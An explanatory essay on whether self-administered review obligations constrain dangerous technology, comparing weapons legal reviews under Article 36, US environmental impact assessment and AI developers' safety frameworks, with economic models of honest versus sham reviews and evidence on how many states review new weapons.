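# Do self-administered review obligations constrain dangerous technology?

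## What is a self-administered review obligation?

A self-administered review obligation requires a party to assess its own technology or project and draw the conclusion itself. Treaties, statutes, funding rules, trade associations and companies' own policies create such obligations. They require, for example, a defence ministry to examine whether its new weapons are lawful, a government agency to study what its dam will do to a river, a manufacturer to compile the safety file for its product, and an AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

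Governments like self-administered review because the people who build a technology usually understand it better than any official does, secrets stay inside the organization, and nobody has to pay for an inspectorate. But the reviewer has a stake in the result, so it is unclear whether these obligations restrain anyone.

Scholars of regulation already group some self-administered review obligations together. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, used the title term for rules that direct organisations to plan towards public goals but let them choose the means. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, likened such rules for firms to the planning duties that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) places on US government agencies. NEPA, passed in 1970, is the basis for American environmental impact assessment, in which agencies study a project's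 likely environmental effects before deciding whether to approve it. The comparison also applies to reviews of weapons and AI models, because the duty has the same five parts in each field: a trigger (the condition that makes a review compulsory), a reviewer inside the reviewed body, a standard, a conclusion and a consequence.

### Three examples

When a defence ministry wants to buy a missile, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the missile's use in some or all circumstances. A lawyer in the same ministry typically carries out this review. If the lawyer finds the missile unlawful, the purchase should stop, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006).

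In December 1980 the US Army Corps of Engineers released the final environmental study of its own Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. The study predicted, among other effects, that cloudier water might occasionally impair fishing. Fourteen months later the Corps' Division Engineer read the study, judged that the dam's benefits outweighed its costs and decided to build it. The Supreme Court describes these events in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989, reproduced on FindLaw).

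In August 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, against thresholds in its own policy. It concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

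| Part | Missile | Dam | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon | A major federal action with significant environmental effects | A deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold |
| Reviewer | A lawyer or committee, usually under the defence ministry | The agency that plans the dam | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises company leaders |
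| Standard | International law that binds the state | The statute's requirements for an adequate study | Thresholds that the company wrote |
| Conclusion | Lawful, unlawful, or lawful under conditions | An account of effects and possible remedies | Threshold crossed, not crossed, or more testing needed |
| Consequence | Halt, modify or restrict the weapon | None prescribed | Safeguards before release and, at the Critical level, during development |

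Each part of the obligation can be weak. An AI developer can rewrite its own thresholds, unlike a ministry, which cannot rewrite the Geneva Conventions to suit a missile. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework to add new safeguards and reflect what future models can do. The revision may well make the framework stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it does. A developer can also control what triggers a review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the internal advisory group settles any doubt about whether the policy covers a model, and company leaders may reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

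### What it is not

Self-administered review resembles three other kinds of oversight. In delegated certification, a regulator authorizes people inside the firm to act on its behalf, as when aviation authorities let an aircraft maker's engineers approve designs. The approval counts as the regulator's, and the regulator can revoke the authority. In a paid third-party audit, an outside company examines the firm, but the firm chooses and pays the auditor. In government inspection, an official has the legal power to examine the firm and punish it.

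External verification means checking by someone who is not an employee of the reviewed party and does not depend on its goodwill. Government inspection normally meets that definition. Paid auditors are not employees, but they often depend on the firm's goodwill because they want next year's contract. Review by an engineer with delegated authority is not external, because the firm employs the engineer.

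Real regimes mix these arrangements. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it. How much that power matters depends on who may use it and how closely they check the organisations' work.

Weapons review comes closest to the pure form. States that have joined the protocol must share their review procedures with one another but, according to the ICRC guide, need not publish their findings or show them to other states. Industry codes without outside audits are also pure, as are AI developers' safety pledges when the company alone decides whether to invite outside review.

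Environmental assessment is partly self-administered. The agency writes the study and makes the decision, but opponents can sue. American judges overturn the agency's judgement only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this lenient test, agencies may rely on their own experts (Council on Environmental Quality, *2000 NEPA Caselaw*). In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial" deference (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025).

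Biological research also combines self-review with outside supervision. A committee at the research institution commonly does the first review, and a government funder oversees it. Product safety files work similarly, since the manufacturer writes the file and a regulator can demand to see it. For riskier products, the law often also requires approval by an outside body.

Some AI developers have moved from purely self-administered review towards a mix of internal and outside review. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an independent third party reviews the company's risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic therefore makes one of the judgements that trigger the outside review. Version 3.2, of April 2026, reduced Anthropic's control somewhat by authorising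 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold the company to its stated mission, to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

### Duties to look and duties to act

A procedural duty requires a party only to carry out a review, whereas a substantive duty requires it to act on the findings, for example by stopping or changing the project. NEPA is the standard example of a purely procedural statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court called it "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025). An agency may therefore go ahead with a project after accurately reporting that it would cause serious damage.

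In the Elk Creek litigation, the Department of Justice (1988) told the Supreme Court that the issue was whether the Corps had prepared an adequate study, not whether building the dam was wise. The Department even offered the opponents' complaints as proof of compliance, because the opponents had taken nearly all their evidence of harm from the Corps' own study.

Article 36 is harder to classify as procedural or substantive. Its text obliges a state only "to determine" whether a weapon would be lawful, which seems procedural, but other rules of international law already forbid the use of unlawful weapons. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to justify" buying a weapon without a favourable determination. On that reading, the substantive duty comes from those other rules, and the state uses the review to find out when the duty applies.

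Whether a duty is legal or voluntary is separate from whether it is procedural or substantive, and a voluntary pledge can demand more on paper than a law does. NEPA legally binds agencies but prescribes no outcome. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a company policy, yet it contains a substantive promise not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The pledge's weakness is that OpenAI interprets it and can amend it, and the 2025 text lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

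A frontier safety framework is a document of this kind in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. It also reports that most such risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. A single company can now have both voluntary and legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its *Preparedness Framework* for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

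### What "constrain" means

Four questions can be put to any of these regimes:

1. Was the review done?
2. Was it done competently?
3. Did it change a decision?
4. Did harm fall as a result?

The third question is whether the duty constrains the party, meaning that the party decides differently because of it. Nobody can directly observe what the party would have done without the duty. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) applies the same condition to treaties, reasoning that if a treaty constrains, a state that signed it would have complied less had it not signed.

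Cancellation is the most visible way a review can change a decision, but a project can also go ahead with restrictions or changes. A ministry lawyer may approve a missile on condition that troops never fire it near towns, and an agency may add a fish hatchery to a dam. A duty can also constrain a party before any review takes place, if engineers drop an illegal design because they know a lawyer will see it. In nominal compliance, a party does what the text of the duty requires but changes none of its decisions as a result. It can still produce a complete archive of competent reviews.

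Even a real constraint may not reduce harm, so harm has to be considered separately. A state that rejects one missile may buy a lawful one that kills as many civilians, and a company that holds back a model may find that a competitor releases an equivalent one.

### Why each question is harder than the one before

An outsider needs only a record of a review to know that it took place, but often no record is public. States decide for themselves who may read their weapons reviews, so the lack of a public record could mean that a review was secret or that it never happened.

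To judge whether a review was competent, a person needs the review, the technical facts behind it and enough expertise to disagree with it. In the Elk Creek case, two state biologists had written a memorandum suggesting that the dam would harm fishing downstream, and the Corps' experts discounted it. The Supreme Court treated this as a technical dispute and deferred to the Corps. A researcher who grades reviews for quality has to settle many such disputes without a court's access to the evidence.

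It is hard to tell whether a review caused a decision. When OpenAI slowed the training of its most advanced models in August 2026, it gave two reasons: the finding about Astra, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of the slowdown the framework produced. Outsiders are just as likely to miss a review's effect, because projects dropped early leave no public record. The ICRC advises states to begin reviewing a weapon at the design stage, before they have spent much on it, and a weapon abandoned then may be recorded only in a confidential memo. The public would therefore see no refusals whether a regime stopped every bad project at the design stage or stopped none.

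The effect of review on harm is even harder to measure, because accidents and casualties have many causes and the worst events are rare. Suppose a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and honest review halves it. The chance of a decade without disaster is then about 95 per cent with review and 90 per cent without, so going that long without one is almost no evidence that review is working.

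### When the careful volunteer

Trying to avoid these problems by comparing parties that accept a duty with parties that do not introduces another problem, because the two groups usually differed before one of them accepted the duty.

In a hypothetical group of 100 chemical plants, 50 are careful and have 2 accidents a year each, and 50 are careless and have 6 each. A trade association launches a self-review scheme that has no effect on safety. Forty careful plants join, because the paperwork is little extra work for them, and so do ten careless ones. The members now have 140 accidents a year, or 2.8 per plant, and the non-members have 260, or 5.2 per plant. Members appear 46 per cent safer, although the total is still 400 accidents a year.

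Selection can also hide a real benefit. Von Stein compares the problem to a medical study in which people choose whether to take a new drug. The sick take it and the healthy decline, so even a useful drug may look harmful. Similarly, an industry scheme that helps its members may look harmful if it mainly attracts firms trying to repair their reputations after a recent disaster.

Researchers could remove this illusion by comparing equally careful plants, but they usually cannot tell which plants are careful, because datasets do not record carefulness or, in the case of governments, political will. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. The best-known exchange concerns an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary international transactions. Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting the rule made countries up to 27 percentage points less likely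 to impose restrictions. Von Stein observed that the share of future signatories with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. After she adjusted for unmeasured motives, the estimate was 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the gap came from other modelling choices. When they held those choices fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction only from 16.4 to 12.9 points. They also argued that a commitment can both screen and constrain, and that governments that change their behaviour shortly before signing may already be responding to the treaty. The same timing problem applies to self-review. If a firm improves its practices in order to join a scheme, the scheme caused the improvement, but a simple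 before-and-after comparison would credit the firm.

When a law covers everybody, researchers no longer have to worry that volunteers differ from those who didn't volunteer, but they also have no uncovered group to compare against. They then look for accidents of timing or scope, such as a rule that applied to some plants a few years before others. Even for treaties, where scholars have argued about the problem for decades, Simmons judged the available methods "highly imperfect".

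## Why would anyone find against themselves?

A party that reviews itself can usually save money by finding nothing. The simplest theory of when it will be honest treats it as a firm that compares costs.

### When honesty pays

A hypothetical firm must review its own product. An honest review costs $2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a defect that costs $50 million to fix. Its expected cost is $2 million plus 20 per cent of $50 million, or $12 million. A sham review, which never finds a defect, costs $0.2 million.

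The sham leaves any defect in place. Suppose a hidden defect comes to light with probability q and then costs the firm $101 million in fines and lost trust. The sham's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is 0.2 plus 20 per cent of 101q, or 0.2 + 20.2q. This exceeds $12 million only when q is above about 58 per cent. If the firm risks only a $1 million fine, which is the cap in California's AI safety law, the sham's expected cost is at most $0.4 million, so it stays below $12 million whatever the value of q.

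Looking for a defect and fixing it are separate decisions. A firm that already knew about a defect would compare the $50 million repair with an expected loss of $101q million, and would repair the defect if q were above about 50 per cent. Between 50 and 58 per cent, the firm would fix a defect it knew about but would rather not look for one. A purely procedural duty could help in that range, provided somebody checks that the review is real. Below 50 per cent, managers who found a defect through an honest review would keep it secret and leave it unrepaired, unless a substantive duty forced them to act.

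Changing one assumption moves the break-even point considerably. In the two accident rows below, an unfixed defect has a 30 per cent chance of causing an accident, and the firm bears the resulting loss on top of any penalty.

| Changed assumption | Honest review, expected cost ($m) | Sham review, expected cost ($m) | Honesty pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.2 + 20.2q | q is above 58% |
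| The only sanction is a $1m fine | 12 | 0.2 + 0.2q | Never |
| The defect costs $2m to fix | 2.4 | 0.2 + 20.2q | q is above 11% |
| An accident would cost the firm $20m | 12 | 1.4 + 20.2q | q is above 52% |
| An accident would cost the firm $200m | 12 | 12.2 + 20.2q | Always |
| The firm pays $101m even for defects it reports | 32.2 | 0.2 + 20.2q | Never |
| The firm pays $5m for defects it reports | 13 | 0.2 + 20.2q | q is above 63% |

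A firm doesn't need a regulator to make it review itself honestly if its own losses from an accident would be large enough. If an accident does $200 million of damage but $180 million of it falls on the neighbours, only the remaining $20 million gives the firm a reason to be honest. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, so this motive fails for the largest disasters.

The last two rows concern penalties for firms that confess. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the economic model in which an authority catches only some offenders. They found that self-reporting saves the authority the expense of detecting people who come forward, and gives those people a certain penalty instead of a risky one. For example, if concealment carries a 30 per cent chance of a $10 million fine, an offender should accept any guaranteed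 fine below $3 million.

The discount can't replace detection, because an offender with no chance of being caught would refuse to pay anything. Someone who confesses to a harmful act already knows about it, but a firm reviewing itself can avoid learning of a defect by reviewing badly. Leniency therefore has to be generous enough to make it worthwhile for firms to look for defects as well as report them.

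### Reviews that need no threat

Organisations don't always act as rational "black boxes" that respond to the risk of penalties, and management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Nash describe it, does not assume that they do. Inside a large organisation, the person who does the review seldom pays for the repair. A staff lawyer or safety engineer may earn the same salary whatever they find, and may worry more about their professional reputation than about the company's budget.

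*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known version of this argument about governments. Chayes and Chayes argue that officials have little time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty, so ministries follow the established rule by routine. An official who wants to break it openly "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". They add that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials feel obliged to keep them. They treat the general tendency to comply as a working assumption, which they say nobody can verify statistically.

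One case is almost a pure self-administered review. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a space-based defence against missiles, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted such systems. Congress insisted that tests conform to the traditional reading of the treaty, which prohibited testing "components" of a space-based system. The Defense Department created a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile-defence programme, to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit usually approved a test because low power or some other design limit kept the device from working as a component.

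Chayes and Chayes judge that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the design limits. The United States would probably not have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union. The case suggests that a review can be honest without convincing outsiders. It is weaker evidence that routine alone keeps reviewers honest, because Congress was demanding compliance at the time.

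If most parties mean to comply, most failures must have causes other than cheating. Chayes and Chayes suggest ambiguous treaty language, lack of capacity and the slowness of social and economic change. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption. An expert group found that most of those that had not reported were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. On this view, the right response to a missing review may be training and money, and a fine would do little good.

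In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer give a different argument for self-review, that it turns up improvements the firm wants anyway. Managers may not search for improvements if the search costs more than they expect to gain. A duty to plan makes them search, and they may then carry out what they find because it is profitable. Coglianese and Lazer recommend compulsory planning mainly where officials cannot measure the harm well and firms differ too much for officials to prescribe one technology.

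Massachusetts based its Toxics Use Reduction Act on that theory. The act requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure relies on the firms' own reports, and a facility needed to carry out only one cheap project to be counted.

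Coglianese and Lazer do not expect self-interest to be enough in most industries. They think the most common case is a firm that would neither plan adequately nor carry out a costly plan unless forced to. Their example is food processing, where investigators can rarely trace an illness to one plant, so a careless plant faces few consequences. They argue that regulators in such industries must enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

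Coglianese and Lazer show that forcing firms to act on what their planning reveals, without also requiring them to plan, can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. It will plan if planning costs less than $100,000. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the firm expects to lose $100,000 even before paying for the planning. It therefore doesn't plan, and the public loses the profitable change as well. A substantive duty to act on the findings thus needs a procedural duty to plan alongside it, and the regulator must be able to inspect the review.

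Early experience with American food-safety rules suggests how hard that is. The rules required processors to identify their own hazards, set limits and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the production line it had chosen to examine was not running. After three years, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In the worked example's terms, q can stay low even with an inspector in the building. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only the firm can spot are also the easiest for it to leave out of its plan.

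### Compliance on paper

Organisations can end up with something much like a sham review without anyone intending to deceive, according to the sociologist Lauren Edelman. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on Edelman's work, explains that the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by employers without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance. They responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies, complaint procedures and other visible structures, which showed respect for the law whether or not managers hired and promoted differently.

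Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how judges came to accept such offices and policies as evidence of compliance, so the employers whom the law was meant to govern helped decide what it required. Heavier fines would not solve this, because a court that accepts an office and a policy as proof of compliance will not impose them. However, an office that a company sets up for show may employ people who take the job seriously, so the company's motive does not prove that its decisions stayed the same.

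The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related case about auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often cannot check what the public cares about, such as whether a hospital treats its patients well, so they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring treatment. Staff then put effort into producing records that an auditor can follow, and people are reassured by the result. The same substitution can happen in self-administered review, because it is far easier to tell whether a file is complete than whether a judgement is sound.

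### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, also challenged the optimistic reading of treaty compliance. They accepted that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment is rare, but suspected that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared the optimists to a school-board member who finds that orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals play no more wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music.

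Downs and his co-authors call their opponents, including Chayes and Chayes, the "managerial" school because these opponents treat breaches as problems to manage. They themselves take the enforcement view, that agreements which demand a lot of states need credible punishment. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must be ready to punish cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend cooperation for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

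The same reasoning applies to self-review. In the worked example, cutting the repair cost from $50 million to $2 million lowers the break-even q from 58 to 11 per cent. Honesty then costs the firm less, even though the firm is no more principled than before. A high rate of completed reviews may therefore mean only that the duty was easy to meet.

The historical evidence in the article favours the enforcement view but does not settle the matter. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators close to automatic. States cheated on the ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s in ways that ambiguous wording cannot explain. Two American aircraft carriers were built at about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser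 was 20 per cent larger than announced.

Treaties at the end of the Cold War look like counterexamples. One cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 per cent, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system had already changed what Moscow would have done without a treaty. They may be right, but they are also setting aside the best evidence against their view.

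Complying with an easy duty may not prevent harm. Chayes and Chayes describe how members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

### When firms share a reputation

In industry schemes, part of the reward for good behaviour goes to competitors. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies too. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes an industry's reputation as a kind of commons, which every firm can use without having to maintain it.

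Suppose an honest review costs one firm $12 million and spares its industry $40 million in expected losses. If 20 equal firms share the benefit, the reviewing firm gains only $2 million, so it will wait for another firm to act. A firm with half of the industry's business would gain $20 million and might go ahead alone. Lenox similarly attributes the persistence of such schemes to a few large companies that have enough at stake to carry on while others benefit for free.

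Membership of a scheme can also attract firms with something to hide, because they gain most from appearing diligent to customers and courts. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox reports signs of it in the US chemical industry's programme. Once they join, firms may become less careful because membership protects them, a problem known as moral hazard.

Competition law stops associations from fining members heavily or boycotting outsiders, so their main punishment is expulsion, which a firm can avoid by leaving first. The threat of expulsion may still deter poor performers from joining just to claim membership, but it has no effect on firms that never join.

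### Rival predictions

These theories would leave different traces in the evidence:

- **Fear of exposure.** Adverse findings become more common when inspectors, whistleblowers or courts are likelier to uncover a defect. They are rarest where repairs are expensive and harm is hard to trace.
- **Routine and professional norms.** Permanent, trained staff review honestly even in secret and without penalties. Most missing reviews come from bodies that lack people or money, and help raises the rate.
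- **Useful discoveries.** A duty merely to look changes decisions, but mostly where the change is cheap or profitable.
- **Symbolic compliance.** Policies, committees and completed forms multiply while decisions stay the same, and courts or regulators accept the paperwork as proof.
- **Shallow duties.** Compliance is high while a duty costs little. When it starts to require real sacrifice, parties break it or rewrite it, unless penalties rise too.
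- **Adverse selection.** Schemes that never expel anyone attract worse performers than schemes that do.

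## Do states review their new weapons?

Weapons review is a hard case for the theory that fear of exposure keeps reviewers honest. A state that skips a review breaks a treaty, but nobody inspects its files and no penalty follows automatically. If states still review their weapons carefully, routine and professional norms are probably a large part of the reason.

### From a new weapon to a legal opinion

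Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, sets out the review duty in one sentence. The duty covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare", but the treaty does not define these terms, and states interpret them differently.

A weapon is usually understood as any instrument that a force can use to commit violence against an enemy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes a "means" of warfare as equipment, other than weapons, that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as software that suggests targets. A "method" is a standing way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms. An officer's choice of tactics on a particular day needs no formal review.

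"New" means new to the state. A decades-old missile needs a review when a country first buys it, and a weapon already in service needs another after a significant change. Weapons that a state owned before it joined the protocol are in theory exempt, according to *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015). When the United Kingdom joined, it declared that the protocol's rules do not apply to nuclear weapons, so its most destructive weapons fall outside Article 36 review.

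The duty to review a weapon starts when a state first studies it and lasts until it enters service. An early check can be brief, and lawyers examine the weapon more closely once there is a design to test. A state that buys abroad cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or the seller's government, because the buyer may have signed different treaties or plan to use the weapon differently.

The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If none does, the reviewer applies general rules, which forbid weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and weapons that would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Boulanin adds a last step, the Martens Clause, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates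 of public conscience" apply where no other rule does. Lawyers dispute whether that clause can by itself make a weapon unlawful, and Buchan thinks it only helps to interpret other rules. At every step the reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon.

Article 36 does not specify who must conduct the review. A standing committee, a single official, or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can do it, provided they know the law and understand the weapon. Buchan doubts that a battlefield commander could review a complex AI system.

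If every use of a weapon would be unlawful, the state may not use it. Far more often, only some uses would be unlawful, and the reviewer attaches conditions. For example, Buchan says a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against unoccupied structures or vehicles. German officials likewise report that legal review alone decides the outcome in only a small number of cases, such as weapons banned by treaty. An honest and competent reviewer will therefore refuse few weapons, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that reviews are lax. The conditions are better evidence of how strict a review is, if outsiders can see them.

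Besides allowing secrecy, Article 36 sets no format for reviews and creates no international body to supervise them.

### Independence and power

The German account comes from the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, for which Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) sent a questionnaire to nine governments on behalf of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The governments were describing themselves, but their answers differ widely on who reviews weapons and what happens after a review. The table shows four of the nine as of 2017.

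| | Sweden | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review began | 1974 | 1978 | Formal system from 1998 | 1974, as policy |
| Reviewer | A delegation of legal, medical, military and technical experts, chosen by the government | A defence ministry working group, then a commission that the Chief of Defence chairs | Military lawyers at a defence think tank | Lawyers in each part of the Defense Department |
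| Force of the finding | Advisory, and the agency can appeal to the government | Binding once the minister approves it | Formal legal advice | A legal opinion; the lawyer alone cannot impose conditions |
| Access | Anyone may request unclassified documents | Officials who need to know | Restricted, because reviews contain classified material | Classified, though department lawyers often share reviews with one another |

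Sweden's review delegation is the most independent of the four but has little formal power. It has the status of a separate public authority, and every agency that handles weapons must report its projects to it. It conducts two or three reviews a year. When it finds a weapon unlawful, it encourages the agency to redesign the weapon or limit its use, and the agency can appeal. In New Zealand, the armed forces' own legal director makes a binding decision with no appeal. A reviewer who can be overruled may still have influence. Belgian officials say their commission's advice is not binding but is usually followed.

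The British procedure is the easiest to follow because the UK Ministry of Defence has published a description of it, *UK Weapon Reviews*. Three lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, work outside their own services' chains of command, normally for three years at a time. They advise the ministry when it decides to fund a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the weapon enters service. One lawyer follows each project and drafts the review, the procurement team checks the technical facts, and a second lawyer must also sign. If troops need a weapon urgently, the lawyers may give their advice orally and write it up later.

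The lawyers also write "non-reviews", which record why a piece of equipment, such as a new radio, did not need a review. This is a sensible safeguard, because a ministry could otherwise quietly avoid a review by deciding that something was not a weapon. But the same lawyers make that decision, and nobody outside the government checks it.

The United States has not joined the protocol and denies that Article 36 binds it as customary law. It reviews weapons because its own Defense Department requires the reviews. The department has no single review body, and its branches define "weapon" differently. The navy's definition, for example, leaves out ships and aircraft that launch weapons. Department policy also does not fix the stage at which the review must happen.

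The dates in the table suggest that the treaty explains only some states' weapons reviews. Sweden and the United States both began in 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol, and the United States never joined. Like the careful volunteers in the chemical-plant example, they would probably have reviewed their weapons without a treaty. The treaty seems to have had some effect elsewhere. Britain set up its formal system when it ratified the protocol, and Belgium created its commission in 2002 expressly to formalise its Article 36 duties.

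### Nine states, or twenty

According to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, the protocol had 174 parties by around 2021. The 22 states it did not bind included the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey, so several heavily armed countries have no duty under Article 36.

In 2006 the ICRC reported that nine states had confirmed to it that they had a review procedure: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2015 Boulanin put the number of parties with a publicly known procedure at 12 to 15. Buchan, writing in 2026, gives "fewer than 20", but takes that figure from a 2019 article in *The Strategist*, an Australian policy publication, so it does not show what has happened since then.

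Jevglevskaja found at least twenty states that review new weapons. She started with the ICRC's nine and added Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, where she interviewed the reviewing authorities. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico had indicated in earlier treaty talks that they respected Article 36. Russia, Italy and Finland had said the same in talks on autonomous weapons, and Israel had described its approach to reviews in 2016. Two of the twenty, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so the list covers 18 of the 174 states that have the duty, about 10 per cent.

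The counts differ mainly because they rest on different evidence. Interviews with the officials who do the reviews are much better evidence than diplomats' assurances in meetings where a good record is useful. Removing the six states that Jevglevskaja lists because of statements in treaty talks, and Israel, which only presented its approach, leaves thirteen, close to Boulanin's range. Some of the growth since 2006 may therefore reflect diplomats talking more about reviews, though some states have certainly built new procedures.

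All these figures could also be too low. Article 36 does not require a permanent committee, so a state might convene a few lawyers whenever it buys a weapon, without telling anyone. The count of states also understates how many of the world's new weapons get a review, because the list includes several of the largest arms producers, though not China.

A state with a review procedure may not use it, or may use it for only some of its weapons. Switzerland told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it had not reviewed weapons systematically before 2007. New Zealand had kept an internal record of its reviews for only about a decade. Sweden does two or three reviews a year, which may or may not cover all its weapon projects. Outsiders cannot check without comparing a list of new weapons with a list of reviews, and governments publish neither in full.

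Boulanin suggests several reasons why most states have no known procedure. Some governments may not know about the duty, and others may lack lawyers, engineers or money. Importers may rely on the exporting country's review, although the law does not let them. Most of the states known to review their weapons are rich, which fits the view of Chayes and Chayes that states often fail to comply because they lack capacity. But the pattern would be much the same if poorer states could afford a basic review and saw no reason to do one. A small country that buys its rifles and vehicles from abroad could start with one trained lawyer and the ICRC's guide.

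About nine in ten parties have no publicly known procedure for Article 36 reviews, which is some evidence against the theory that states comply with easy duties. Article 36 requires little of a state, and the reviewer will usually approve the weapon. Apparently, a duty can require so little that states do not complete even the paperwork if nobody asks to see it.

### Which weapons have reviews stopped?

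Little public information exists on this point. The Belgian, Dutch, Swedish and British accounts in the compendium describe committees and paperwork in some detail, but none names a weapon that failed review. No government has published the figures needed to calculate what share of its weapons reviewers rejected, restricted or sent back for redesign.

The best evidence that reviews change decisions comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch review commission can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it. By 2017 it had approved "only very few" weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions bind the armed forces through operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence. In 2015 the commission extensively revised an earlier opinion, so approval was not always final.

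Dutch officials also explain why formal rejections are hard to find. Reviewers tell the service requesting a weapon early on if they are likely to refuse it, so that the service can withdraw the request or propose something else. This saves money and avoids a dispute, but a withdrawn request does not count as a rejection.

The Dutch account still does not show how large the effect is. A condition might force an army to abandon a planned use of a new shell, or it might repeat a safety distance that the army already observed. Outsiders cannot tell which is typical without the text of the conditions. The Belgian evidence shows a little more concretely what reviewers contribute. Belgian researchers fired non-lethal projectiles at substitutes for the human body, and the commission used such studies to recommend lawful ways of using these weapons and to suggest guidelines on safe distances.

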